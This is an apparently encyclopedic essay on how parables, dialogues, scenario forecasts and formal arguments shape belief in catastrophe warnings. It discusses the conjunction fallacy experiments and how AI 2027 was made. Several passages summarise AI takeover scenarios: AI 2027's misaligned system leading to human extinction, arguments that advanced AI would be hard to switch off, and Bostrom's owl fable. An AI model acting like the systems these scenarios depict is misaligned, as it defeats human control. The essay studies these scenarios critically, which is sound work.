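# Fiction and mathematics in writing about catastrophe, and their effect on credibility

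## Catastrophe scenarios and the forms in which they are written

Catastrophe scenarios describe how humanity might die out or civilisation might collapse. Philosophers, economists, computer scientists and novelists write them about nuclear war, engineered disease, climate change and asteroids, and most recent examples are about artificial intelligence (AI). Many of these writers present their warnings as a fable, an invented conversation, a theorem or a probability calculation instead of a plain report. Whether the form affects how much readers believe a warning is a separate question from whether the warning is true, and discussing it requires some specific terms.

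The worst outcomes are usually called existential risks. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2013) defined an existential risk as one that threatens the early extinction of intelligent life originating on Earth, or the "permanent and drastic destruction" of that life's potential for desirable development. The second part covers cases where people survive, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. A world war that killed a tenth of humanity would fall outside the definition if the survivors rebuilt.

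In the broadest sense, a scenario is a description of a sequence of future events, which the writer may intend as a forecast, an illustration or fiction. Some institutions use the word more narrowly. The *Annex I Glossary* of the IPCC, the United Nations panel that assesses climate science, defines a scenario as a plausible and internally consistent description of how the future may develop, and adds that scenarios are "neither predictions nor forecasts". Writers on AI often use the word without that restriction.

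### Why there is no record to check

An insurer estimates how likely a driver is to crash by looking at past crashes among similar drivers. Statisticians call such a set of comparable cases a reference class. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that extinction by AI has no usable reference class. They think the candidates that forecasters have tried, such as animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, provide no evidence about whether anyone will build a superintelligent machine or lose control of it.

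*An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) describes an "anthropic shadow" over the historical record. Our past cannot include an event that would have prevented our existence, however probable that event was, so the absence of such events is weaker evidence that we are safe from extinction than it seems.

Waiting for more data may not help much either. Under Bayes' rule, a person who compares two theories multiplies the odds between them by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the new evidence on one theory divided by its probability on the other. Suppose one theory has AI destroying humanity in 2040 and a rival theory has it never doing so. Both imply a quiet 2030, so when 2030 does pass quietly, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. This isn't true of every theory about catastrophes without precedent, though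 *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* treats it as a general feature of them. A theory that puts the danger at 10% every year gives ten quiet years a probability of only about 35%, so anyone who held it ought to lose some confidence after a quiet decade. A commenter on the essay raised a different objection, that astronomers who saw a moon-sized meteor heading for their planet could work out the result from physics even if no meteor had ever hit it. Good theory can substitute for past cases, as it does for asteroids, but nobody has theory of that quality for war, engineered disease or AI.

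The estimates therefore vary widely. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal cites a survey in which AI experts put the chance of extinction within five years at between 1 in 100 billion and 1 in 10. Beard and colleagues reviewed 66 sources and found that 45% relied at least partly on subjective opinion, including every source that dealt with AI.

A reader who cannot compare a warning with past cases has to judge it by other things, such as the author's standing, the quality of the prose, the look of the argument, or the presence of a number. Narayanan and Kapoor think people tend to take a risk more seriously when it has a number attached, even if the number is a guess. Critics also judge warnings by their form. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) criticizes the AI book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*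 for its parables, and a commenter replied that arguments about machines nobody has yet built must be logical rather than empirical.

### Stories

The shortest narrative form is the parable, an invented tale whose point the reader applies to another subject. In *The unfinished fable of the sparrows* (Bostrom, 2014), a flock decides to find an owl egg and raise the owl as a helper. One sparrow asks whether they should first learn how to tame owls. The elder replies that finding an egg will be hard enough, and the flock leaves to look for one. Two or three birds stay behind and try to work out how to tame owls, with no owl to practise on. The owl stands for a machine more intelligent than people. The tale includes no argument that such a machine would resemble an owl, so the reader has to accept the comparison without one.

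In a dialogue, a character can raise the objections to the author's argument. In 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Rocket Alignment Problem*, a dialogue set in a world that has aeroplanes but no celestial mechanics. Alfonso thinks a pilot can point a spaceplane at the Moon and steer as needed. Beth answers that nobody yet knows how to plot any path that ends there. Readers get each doubt together with its answer, but Yudkowsky writes both parts, so Alfonso's objections are only as strong as Yudkowsky makes them.

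Novels present catastrophe through characters and a plot. Vernor Vinge's *Marooned in Realtime* follows a few travellers who reach the far future and find the rest of humanity gone. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, Yudkowsky recalls a discussion in which someone cited one of these travellers, Tunç Blumenthal, to argue that linking brains to computers would not raise intelligence much. Yudkowsky objected that Blumenthal had lost most of his hardware, then noticed that they were both treating a fictional character as evidence.

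A scenario forecast is a story with dates, offered as a best guess. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, for example, begins in mid-2025 with unreliable AI assistants.

### Formal arguments

*On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman 2009) applies a theorem, a conclusion derived from stated conditions, to global warming. Economists who assess a policy usually multiply the cost of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. If each outcome on an endless list is half as likely as the one before but twice as costly, every entry adds the same amount and the total grows without limit. Weitzman's "Dismal Theorem" is a far more general result of this kind. As the economist William Nordhaus restates it, the theorem requires strong aversion to risk and "fat tails", meaning that probability shrinks slowly as outcomes become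 more extreme. Under those conditions the expected value may not exist, in which case standard cost-benefit analysis cannot be used.

A multiplied probability estimate breaks an unprecedented event into steps that do have precedents:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B)

Martin Hellman estimated the chance of nuclear war growing out of a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis by multiplying the probabilities of four steps leading to it. Researchers who study the deliberate enhancement of influenza viruses have multiplied the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that containment then fails. The arithmetic is easy to follow, but it does little to settle how large the risk is. Beard and colleagues point out that Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby used the same simple model of a laboratory escape as Ron Fouchier, yet their estimate differed from his by a factor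 of more than ten million.

Expected-value calculations multiply a probability by what is at stake. Bostrom supposes that a billion people could live on Earth for another billion years. That makes 10¹⁸ years of life, or roughly 10¹⁶ lives of a century each. An action that cut existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point (10⁻⁸) would be worth 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives, or a hundred million.

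In a simulation, a computer calculates how several quantities affect one another over time. The best-known example is World3, which tracked population, industry, food, resources and pollution, and was the model behind the 1972 book *The Limits to Growth*. In *The field of scenarios*, Goeminne and Mutombo describe World3's output as a picture of where the world was heading if nothing profound changed.

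### Mathematics that works and mathematics that decorates

Mathematics is decorative if the argument is just as strong without the symbols. Weitzman needed mathematics to establish when the sum has a finite value, since intuition is no guide to that. Bostrom's multiplication is simpler but still useful, because it lets critics see exactly which inputs to attack, such as the billion years or the assumption that a life in the distant future counts as much as one today. By contrast, an invented formula such as "R = T × F, where R is risk, T is technological power and F is human folly" is decorative if nobody has measured T or F, because it conveys only that foolish people with powerful technology are dangerous.

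In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt criticize the use of "spurious theorems" in their own field. Researchers insert these to lend authority to experimental results that the theorems do not support. Lipton recalls an experienced colleague advising that an early paper needed more equations, because equations tend to convince reviewers of technical depth even when they are hard to decipher. This anecdote comes from one field and concerns reviewers rather than the public.

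Writing about catastrophe can also borrow its layout from mathematics. The 2026 essay *Existential risk from AI*, addressed to mathematicians, presents its case as numbered statements, each followed by an "Argument" where a textbook would have a proof. Statement 9 is that mathematics and coding are two key ingredients of AI research; a commenter replied that mathematics is not a key ingredient. The numbering does not prove the statements, but it did give the commenter a specific claim to dispute.

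Deleting the symbols does not always expose a weak argument, because sometimes the mathematics is needed for a formal result and the weakness is in the step from that result to the world. *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators* (2025) argues that certain very flexible systems have "dense catastrophes", concludes that they are "therefore unaligned", and derives a corollary titled "AI Safety Research Impossibility". In the mathematics of catastrophe theory, a catastrophe is a point where a smooth change in the input makes the output jump. Such a jump can be harmless, as when a thermostat switches on. The argument therefore needs a bridging assumption, an unproved claim that connects a formal result to a conclusion about the world, to get from jumps to disasters. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) examines leading arguments, formal and informal, that advanced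 AI would be hard to switch off, and finds that each needs substantial extra assumptions to support a fear of catastrophe.

### Forecast or illustration

Stories need to be sorted in a similar way. *Scenario types and techniques* (Börjeson et al., 2006) classifies scenarios by the question the user wants answered: what will happen, what can happen, or how to reach a chosen target. A forecast answers the first question, and it fails if the event has not happened by the predicted date. An illustration shows what can happen, or how a mechanism works. Bostrom's fable is an illustration, so the fact that sparrows do not hold meetings does not refute it. A critic could fairly object, however, that people build their machines rather than hatching them from found eggs.

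Goeminne and Mutombo attribute much of the distrust of *The Limits to Growth* to a misunderstanding of what its projections were for. Readers make such mistakes partly because a story looks the same whatever purpose its author had in mind. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, Yudkowsky illustrates this with a parody in which the hero carries a titanium sword with 30% probability, an iron crowbar with 20% and a black discus with 45%. A novelist has to choose one weapon to keep the book readable, so the text doesn't show how unsure the author was.

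### Five things a text can change

Researchers who test whether a text is persuasive may measure its rated quality, its perceived credibility, or readers' credence (the probability they assign to the claim), concern, or willingness to act. Writers often treat evidence about one of these as evidence about another.

Suppose a charity prints a leaflet about a wheat fungus that no fungicide can kill. Half the readers get a plain page of facts, and the rest get the same page plus the diary of a baker whose flour is running out.

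| Outcome | Question to the reader | Plain leaflet | Leaflet with diary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated quality | How good a piece of writing is this? (0–10) | 5.0 | 6.5 |
| Perceived credibility | How far do you trust it? (0–10) | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Credence | How likely is a world famine from this fungus by 2050? | 4% | 4% |
| Concern | How much does the prospect worry you? (0–10) | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Willingness to act | Would you give $10 to a seed bank? (share answering yes) | 12% | 12% |

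The diary made the leaflet better to read and the famine more worrying. It didn't change readers' credence in the famine, nor should it have, because a story about an imaginary baker is not evidence about a fungus. A charity that asked readers only about the leaflet's quality would wrongly conclude that the diary had convinced them. A dull appendix of laboratory results might raise credence to 8% while lowering readers' ratings of the writing.

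A reader's trust in a report (credibility) is distinct from their belief that the catastrophe it describes will happen (credence). A reader can trust a careful report completely and, because of it, put the risk at one in a million. Yudkowsky observes that people who had watched the *Terminator* films did not hide in fallout shelters on 29 August 1997, the date of the films' nuclear war, yet they still bring up the films in discussions of AI as if citing a historical case. The films changed what people think of without making them believe it would happen. Stated willingness to act also needs to be interpreted cautiously, since agreeing to donate $10 is easier than donating it.

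### What a study can establish

If the charity gave everyone the diary and found an average concern of 6, it would have learned very little, because its readers might already have been that worried. A control group, which reads something else or nothing, provides a comparison. If that group reads the plain leaflet, the researcher can measure the effect of adding the diary, whereas if it reads an article about gardening, the researcher measures the combined effect of the diary and the facts.

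Random assignment means that researchers use chance, such as a coin toss, to determine which version each person reads. If readers chose for themselves, anxious people might pick the diary, and their anxiety would then look like an effect of the diary. With random assignment, the groups differ beforehand only by chance, and statisticians can calculate how large a difference chance would ordinarily produce. A much larger difference is good evidence that the text caused it, though other readers, or the same readers six months later, may respond differently.

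A before-and-after survey, in which the same people answer the same question twice, can show that their answers changed but cannot by itself show why. Suppose average credence among readers of a diary leaflet rises from 4% to 7% over a month in which a real harvest fails. If it rises from 4% to 6% over the same month in a randomly chosen control group that never saw the leaflet, the leaflet's estimated effect is one percentage point rather than three. The first survey can also affect the second, because people who remember their earlier answer may repeat it to seem consistent.

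## How detail should change a probability, and how it does

A survey with a control group can show that a story changed its readers' credence. To call the change a mistake, we also need to know how much the story should have changed it. Probability theory provides part of the answer by limiting how the probability of a detailed story can relate to the probabilities of its parts, though it can't establish how likely a famine is.

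### The conjunction rule

Take any two claims, A and B. Whenever A is true, B is either true as well or false, so

P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B)

P(A) is the sum of P(A and B) and P(A without B). No probability is below zero, so P(A and B) cannot be larger than P(A). This is the conjunction rule. The two probabilities are equal only if A has no chance of happening without B. The rule holds whether or not A and B influence each other. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman note in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983) that several rival systems for measuring uncertainty obey it too. "A crop fungus will arrive by ship in March and cause a famine" therefore cannot be more probable than "a crop fungus will cause a famine", even though the added detail makes it a better opening for a story.

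The probability of a longer story comes from multiplying the probabilities of its steps. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening given that all the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has a probability of 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. At 90% a step it would be about 35%, and at 95% about 60%.

The words "given that all the earlier ones have happened" matter because earlier events can make later ones much more likely. A town may be very unlikely to flood next year, but almost certain to flood if the dam above it bursts. A critic who multiplies the stand-alone probabilities of the burst and the flood will get a figure that is far too low. For this reason, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith multiplies conditional probabilities in his estimate of the risk from AI.

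In *Burdensome Details*, on the site Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky suggests doing the same calculation by adding bits of improbability. Each bit halves the probability, so a claim with a chance of 1 in 2 has one bit and a claim with a chance of 1 in 16 has four. The essay's example comes from a 1981 experiment in which 68% of subjects thought President Reagan was more likely to both support unwed mothers and cut funds to local governments than to support unwed mothers. If the support has four bits and the cuts add one, the pair has five, or a chance of 1 in 32. The subjects behaved as if they were averaging the two claims, so that the believable one made up for the other.

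### Many routes to one outcome

Readers of a warning usually care less about the story than about how it ends, and the ending can be likely even when the story is not. If a chemical plant stays safe only when ten safeguards all hold, and each has an 80% chance of holding given that the earlier ones held, the chance of an accident is 89%. Yet no particular accident is likely. The first safeguard fails in 20% of cases, the first holds and the second fails in 16%, and the first six hold and the seventh fails in only about 5%. A novel in which the seventh safeguard is the first to fail would therefore have about a 5% chance of being right about how the plant fails, although the chance of some accident is 89%.

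The probabilities of the accident stories can be added together because no two of the stories can both be true. An improbable story can therefore illustrate a probable outcome, and "it won't happen like that" is a weak reply to it. An accident is also at least as probable as any one of the ways it might occur.

The two calculations use the same numbers, but they put the probability of catastrophe at 11% if every step must go wrong to cause it and 89% if every step must go right to prevent it. Someone who thinks an AI catastrophe unlikely can list ten steps of the first kind, and someone who thinks it likely can list ten of the second. They disagree mostly about which list is right, and multiplying more carefully won't resolve that.

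According to a page on the Alignment Forum, also titled *Burdensome Details*, an author needs evidence for every added detail, whereas the details left open "can be summed over". For example, "some safeguard fails" covers all ten accidents, but specifying the seventh safeguard excludes the other nine.

Tversky and Kahneman noticed that people who judge by stories can also underrate an outcome that could come about in many unlikely ways, such as the failure of a careful plan. The plan's success would follow from a chain of likely steps, so it seems more probable than failure even when the two are equally probable. Such people may therefore overrate a catastrophe with a plausible sequence of causes and underrate one that could happen in many unlikely ways.

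### What a story can prove

If a minister insists that a country with full grain stores can never starve, a story in which damp ruins the stores during the same winter as the fungus is a proper answer. It shows one way the country could starve and that the events involved are consistent with each other. Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination, establish that an outcome is feasible and help to set bounds on its probability, but they object to using scenarios as the main way to judge how probable it is.

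Even the proof of consistency depends on how much the author spells out. A sentence such as "the machine then copied itself abroad" can hide a step that would turn out to be impossible if someone tried to explain it in ten pages. A path with no contradiction might still have a probability of one in three or one in a billion, and readers can't tell which from the prose.

Yudkowsky advises taking a scenario apart and asking how the author knows each detail. In the essay's example, a futurist describes a slide into nanotechnological war that begins when China refuses to abide by an arms agreement. The futurist may have good evidence that such wars are possible, but that evidence doesn't support the detail about China, "though it is all told as one story". This test is fair for forecasts but harsh on illustrations, which have to name some country.

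### The likeliest story and the median future

A writer can build a scenario by choosing the most probable next event at each point. Nothing odd ever happens in the resulting story, and its events tend to happen quickly.

Suppose a town builds a bridge in five stages, each with a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking three. The single most likely history, in which no stage is delayed and the bridge opens after five years, has a probability of 0.6⁵, or about 8%. A history with one delay, say in the second stage, has a probability of about 5%, and each history with more delays is less likely still. But there are many histories with two or more delays, and their combined probability is 66%. The median time to opening is nine years, the earliest point by which the bridge is more likely than not to be open.

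*Thoughts on AI 2027*, which MIRI published as its author's own view and not the institute's, applies this reasoning to the scenario forecast by Kokotajlo and colleagues. It compares their step-by-step method with the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own projects will take. A war over Taiwan, a large terrorist attack or a sudden tariff on computer chips is each too unlikely to include in the most plausible story, but some events of that sort will happen. Lucky breakthroughs will happen too, but the author thinks they can't speed things up as much as a war or firm regulation could slow them down. The essay therefore puts the loss of human control at the end of 2027 in the likeliest single story, and around 2030 or 2031 in the median one. Adding a war to the story wouldn't fix this, because the story would then include a surprise but depend on one that is unlikely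 to happen.

The essay does not distinguish the most likely date from the date in the most likely story, and the two can differ. It also cites the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, whose probability curves for the arrival of human-level AI peaked around the end of 2027 and had their medians in 2031. Those curves show probabilities for dates, and each date pools many different stories. In the bridge example, the bridge is most likely to open after nine years even though the most likely story takes five, because ten different histories lead to a nine-year bridge. A curve over dates can also peak early because the possible delays stretch over decades, while nothing can arrive before today.

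The author predicted that people would later call the scenario too fast, and that much of the complaint would come from not understanding this point. The defence works if a scenario's authors state their median next to the story. Otherwise it would excuse almost any missed date.

### Form as evidence

Judging an argument partly by its form is reasonable if sound arguments have that form more often than unsound ones do, and Bayes' rule shows how much the form should count. Suppose a reader thinks an argument has a 10% chance of being sound, and then sees that it contains mathematical notation. If notation appears in 60% of sound arguments of this kind and 50% of unsound ones, the likelihood ratio is 60/50, or 1.2. The odds that the argument is sound rise from 1:9 to 1.2:9, which raises the probability to 1.2/10.2, or about 12%.

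That is a small gain from something that can dominate a first impression. By contrast, a referee who approves 90% of sound arguments and 10% of unsound ones gives a ratio of 9, and the referee's approval takes the same reader from 10% to 50%. All these percentages are invented, but they show that the strength of a sign depends on how much more often it accompanies good arguments than bad ones.

AI systems now let people produce fluent prose and correct mathematics with little effort. This can weaken both as signals, although that is an inference from the arithmetic, not a measured effect. When notation took years of training to produce, readers could infer something about the author from its presence. If anyone can add it, and it appears in, say, 90% of sound arguments and 88% of unsound ones, a reader who was 10% confident that an argument was sound should stay at roughly 10% after seeing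 notation in it. The mathematics would be no less correct, but readers would learn less from its presence about the care that went into the rest of the argument, including any bridging assumption.

Detail can also be evidence that a report is true, and in daily life it is often good evidence. A neighbour who says that the bakery on Mill Lane burned down at six this morning, while the owner stood outside in slippers, has probably seen it, whereas one who mentions "a fire somewhere" may be repeating a rumour. By the conjunction rule, the slippers make the full report less probable than the fire alone, but they are also evidence that the neighbour was there, so they can properly raise a listener's credence in the fire. Details in a forecast about 2040 may show that the author knows the subject or has worked hard, but they can't come from having watched it happen, so readers who trust detailed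 forecasts the way they trust detailed witnesses may be misled.

### Experiments on added detail

Tversky and Kahneman gave 142 undergraduates a sketch of Linda, a single and outspoken woman of 31 who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They asked which was more probable, that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second was chosen by 85% of the students, though it cannot be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The psychologists argued that people judge probability by representativeness, meaning how well a description matches their picture of the person or process behind it. When the sketch was replaced with only the words "31-year-old woman", almost everyone avoided this error.

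Their items about future events come closer to catastrophe writing. In April 1982 they asked 245 students to estimate the chances of various events in 1983. That July they put similar questions to 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. Each person saw either a bare outcome or the same outcome with a possible cause. The figures below are geometric means, a kind of average that a few very high answers do not dominate.

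| Outcome in 1983 | Who estimated | Outcome alone | Added cause | Cause and outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A flood drowns over 1,000 people in North America (California in the detailed version) | Students | 2.2% | An earthquake | 3.1% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% | Forecasters | 0.22% | A dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.36% |
| The US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations | Forecasters | 0.14% | A Russian invasion of Poland | 0.47% |

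Adding the invasion to the question more than tripled the professionals' estimate, when it should have lowered the estimate or left it unchanged. Tversky and Kahneman think the detailed question makes people think about how likely a break in relations would be if Russia did invade, and that this high probability raises their estimates. They suspect that the oil item showed a smaller effect because a large fall in consumption already makes people think of prices.

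Another of their items supports this idea. It describes Mr P., a mild-mannered importer with a conviction for smuggling, whom the police are investigating. Students ranked four possible findings, with 1 as the most probable. "Mr P. killed one of his employees" had an average rank of 3.17. When the statement added that he did it to stop the employee from talking to the police, the rank improved to 2.90. Across several such problems, Tversky and Kahneman found that a motive tends to make a statement seem more probable when it explains the act, seems fairly likely in itself and would not have occurred to the reader unprompted, which are much the same qualities that a thriller writer looks for in a motive.

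Yudkowsky's rule of thumb, drawn from the Poland question, is that forecasters should recoil at the word "and" and divide their estimate for the pair of events it joins by at least four. Lowering the estimate is right, but the factor of four comes from that one question. The factor was about 1.6 for the oil question and 1.4 for the flood question. Tversky and Kahneman also warn that they designed their problems to provoke errors, so their results do not show how common such errors are in ordinary reading.

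### Did people misread the questions?

Critics have long suspected that the subjects were answering a different question. Someone who sees "bank teller" beside "feminist bank teller" might take the first to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, in which case judging the second more probable is not a mistake.

Tversky and Kahneman anticipated this. They asked 119 new students to rate each statement on a scale from 1 to 9, which gave the students less reason to read the two as mutually exclusive. Even so, 82% rated the feminist bank teller higher. They also tried the wording "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", which helped, but 57% of the students still broke the rule.

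Another test used neither the word "probability" nor the word "and". Students chose a sequence of colours to bet on, and would win $25 if it turned up in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One sequence was red, green, red, red, red, and another was the same with an extra green at the front. The longer one can never appear without the shorter one, yet 65% of those who played for real money bet on it, presumably because it looked more like what a mostly green die would produce.

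Each forecaster in the Poland item saw only one statement. The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* argues that those who rated the break in relations on its own could not have taken it to mean a break without an invasion, because nobody had mentioned an invasion to them.

A better objection to that design is that a forecaster who reads the bare question may not think of Poland. A colleague who reads the longer version learns of a route that the first one missed, and may sensibly give a higher number. Neither has contradicted themselves. Tversky and Kahneman reserve the word "fallacy" for people who compare the two statements directly, and call a difference between groups a "conjunction error". The two averages cannot both be right, but the experiment doesn't show whether mentioning the invasion pushed one group's estimate too high or omitting it left the other's too low. Relations were not suspended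 in 1983, but that doesn't help us choose between 0.14% and 0.47%. The difference matters for catastrophe writing because a scenario that reminds readers of a neglected danger may make their credence more accurate.

The wording of the question also makes a large difference. When Tversky and Kahneman asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% of students gave the second a higher figure. Only 25% did when asked how many of 100 men fitted each description, and 11% did when also asked how many of the men were over 55. According to Collins's *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer uses results like these to argue that many supposed biases vanish when researchers ask about frequencies. That is nearly true of the heart attack question. It is less reassuring about extinction, where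 there are no hundred cases to count, though a forecaster could still ask in how many of 100 imagined futures two events both occur.

Misreading probably explains some of the errors, and better questions prevent many more. Scenarios are still a worry, because a published story seldom prompts readers to compare it with a shorter version.

### Imagining an event

A reader of a scenario also pictures the event, which may make it seem more likely even without new information. Before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, had 97 undergraduates imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought a Carter victory more likely than those who imagined Ford winning did. In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined either a good or a bad season for a college football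 team that had been champions. Those who imagined a good season more often predicted that the team would be invited to a major end-of-season game, but predictions of the team's record showed no such effect.

Some of Carroll's students also had to explain the event they imagined, and their answers did not differ from those of students who only imagined it. Carroll therefore attributes the effect to the availability heuristic, by which people judge an event more likely the more easily it comes to mind. The Poland scenario may have alerted people to a possibility they had missed, but the exercise in Carroll's first experiment probably did not, because everyone already knew that either candidate could win.

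Koehler's 1991 review, *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, found the same pattern across studies, that people who explain or imagine a possibility become more confident that it is true. Later work still relies on the review, and Tešić and Hahn describe the effect of explanations as a consistent finding. Unlike Carroll, Koehler attributes the effect to the way a person imagines an outcome, by temporarily assuming that it is true and checking how well it fits the evidence. Koehler argues that any task requiring this assumption is enough to raise confidence. Reading a scenario forecast seems to be such a task, since readers have to suppose that certain events happened and follow how each led to the next. However, none of these studies concerned extinction, and the end of civilisation is much harder to picture than a football season.

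Scenario exercises run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock suggest that trying to cancel the effect by imagining several futures instead of one can create a new problem. The experts who took part gave probabilities that added up to more than one, although only one of the futures could happen. Someone who considers peace, stalemate and war in turn, for example, might find each story convincing enough to give it 50%, for a total of 150%. Adding up the figures reveals the error, but it doesn't show which probabilities to lower.

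In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) asked 960 people in the United States to rate the likelihood of AI failures that they either imagined themselves or read about. Each participant read one of 24 short scenarios about a fictional chatbot called Waso, in one of two forms, both assigned at random. One form gave only the situation, such as asking Waso for recipes for a friend with a nut allergy. These participants thought of something that could go wrong and rated how likely it was. The other form also described the failure, in this case a recipe with nuts in it, and participants rated how likely that "or something similar" was in the real world.

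Participants mostly rated the failures as likely whether they had read them or thought of them, so the study gives no clear sign that a supplied story is more convincing than one people invent themselves. It is also a poor test of that, because the people who invented a failure often had a different one in mind from the one the researchers had written, and each version of each scenario had only about 20 readers. The phrase "or something similar" meant that participants were rating a whole range of failures, so extra detail in the description did not make the event less probable.

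An earlier survey by Tolsdorf and colleagues found that people considered most risks from chatbots unlikely. Li and colleagues conjecture that their own participants gave higher ratings because a concrete situation is easier to relate to than an abstract risk. That fits Carroll's result. But the two surveys differed in their participants and in the risks they covered, and many of the Waso scenarios retell incidents that really happened, so the high ratings may have been accurate. About 93% of the participants had used such tools, so unlike readers of extinction scenarios, they were judging mishaps they could have met in an ordinary week.

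## Authors' own reasons for writing scenarios as stories

Detail can make a forecast sound more likely than it is, and many writers of catastrophe scenarios know this and write stories anyway. When they explain why, they can describe how they worked and usually know what they were trying to do, though they may forget their motives or present them in a flattering light. They have no special knowledge of how their stories affected readers.

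Authors' explanations of their reasons are fullest for AI 2027, a scenario forecast that former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose systems learn to do AI research during 2027 and then improve very quickly. When warning signs suggest that the newest system may not have the goals its makers intended, a committee votes on whether to slow down. In the "Race" ending, the company continues and humanity dies. In the "Slowdown" ending, it fixes the problem, and a small group of executives and officials ends up controlling the AI systems.

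### Making AI 2027

In jasmi.news' *forecasts vs. fiction*, an interview with the writer Jasmine Sun, Kokotajlo traces the method to a workshop at AI Impacts, a small research group. Participants wrote stories about the future of AI against a timer. Some wrote dated timelines, and others described a day in the life of an invented character. Kokotajlo's timeline grew into *What 2026 Looks Like*, a 2021 blog post that took about two months of half-time work.

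AI 2027 was a much larger job. Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland worked on it for a couple of months before Thomas Larsen, Jonas Vollmer and Romeo Dean joined them. They wrote one period at a time, starting with the end of 2024. When they reached the strangest parts of 2027, they stopped to play war games, in which each participant took the role of a government, a company or another party. They considered publishing the events of one game as the scenario, but instead wrote the text from scratch, using ideas from the games.

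In one game the players asked their advanced AI to build a reliable lie detector. American and Chinese leaders could then question each other's cabinets every day about whether they were cheating on a treaty, which made it easier to agree on one. The president also used the machine to test officials for loyalty. Many failed, and the crisis that followed included a coup and a countercoup. Kokotajlo says the team hadn't thought about lie detectors until then.

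More than 100 people commented on the December 2024 draft. The authors had little evidence to guide the political parts of the story. In an earlier draft, SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, became law. The bill failed, and the published version has no meaningful regulation. The authors asked think-tank staff and congressional aides who would win the 2028 presidential election, but nobody knew, and they chose J. D. Vance as the winner. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, then rewrote the text several times to make it more engaging.

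Kokotajlo stresses that the authors first chose the events as their best guess and made the story entertaining afterwards. This reasonably answers anyone who suspects them of inventing events for the sake of the plot. But it doesn't help a reader of the finished text distinguish Vance's victory, which came from asking around, from the growth in computing power, which the authors researched at length, because Alexander's prose presents both equally well.

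### Kokotajlo's reasons

According to *Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland on Their AI 2027 Report* (Frazier, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025), Kokotajlo could find estimates of when human-level AI would arrive, definitions of it, and essays for and against involving the government, but no concrete account of how it was all supposed to go. He wanted to supply one alongside the other work.

Writing events in order also helps authors notice things they had missed. In his 2021 post, when Kokotajlo reached the years in which everyone talks to chatbots, he had to consider what they would say when asked about their feelings. He guessed that companies would train them to give a dull official line, and that users would then demand more personality. In a later, unpublished scenario, he noticed that companies a few months behind the leader would have a selfish reason to call for safety rules.

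Writing a scenario sometimes changes the writer's forecast. Kokotajlo and Lifland have run exercises in which people spend a couple of hours writing out the next few decades of AI. Several participants listed the advances they expected soon, skipped ahead fifteen years to superintelligence, and could not explain the gap, so they moved the date closer. Kokotajlo thinks the exercise made their vague opinions coherent, and he may be right. But Koehler's review found that people who imagine an outcome grow more confident in it, so two hours of imagining superintelligence could shorten someone's timeline for that reason alone. To separate the two explanations, the organisers would need a comparison group that wrote out a slow future in equal detail.

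Another reason is accountability, because a dated claim can be publicly proven wrong. Two people who write dated scenarios can also find the year their stories diverge and wait to see who was right. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* checks the 2021 post against what happened. The United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, while the post had predicted mid-2024. AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2022 instead of 2025, and a predicted rise in AI propaganda had not happened. Alexander still judged the post, written before ChatGPT existed, to be a basically reasonable history of the years it covered.

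Jessica Dai of the magazine Reboot doubts that the authors would accept a failed date as a refutation. In *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, her Reboot conversation with the AI researcher Saffron Huang, she predicts that if an event due in November 2025 failed to happen, the authors would reply that the general trend had held. The worry is fair, since there is no agreed way to score a story with dozens of events. But the authors do publish revisions. In 2026 the AI Futures Project moved Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can replace a leading company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028.

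Kokotajlo also wants more experts to publish what they expect. He says dozens of people could have written the 2021 post but were busy building AI or trying to make it safe, and that others can't criticise a forecast until it is written down. He also says it is an open secret that many employees of AI companies expect something like AI 2027, though this is one insider's impression and not based on a count.

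### A forecast that its authors do not expect to come true

When asked how a scenario forecast differs from science fiction, Kokotajlo answers that most fiction is written to entertain or to prove a point, while AI 2027 was an attempt, based on a great deal of research, to guess what would happen. By this account, the difference is mostly in the author's intention, which readers have to take on trust unless they inspect the research.

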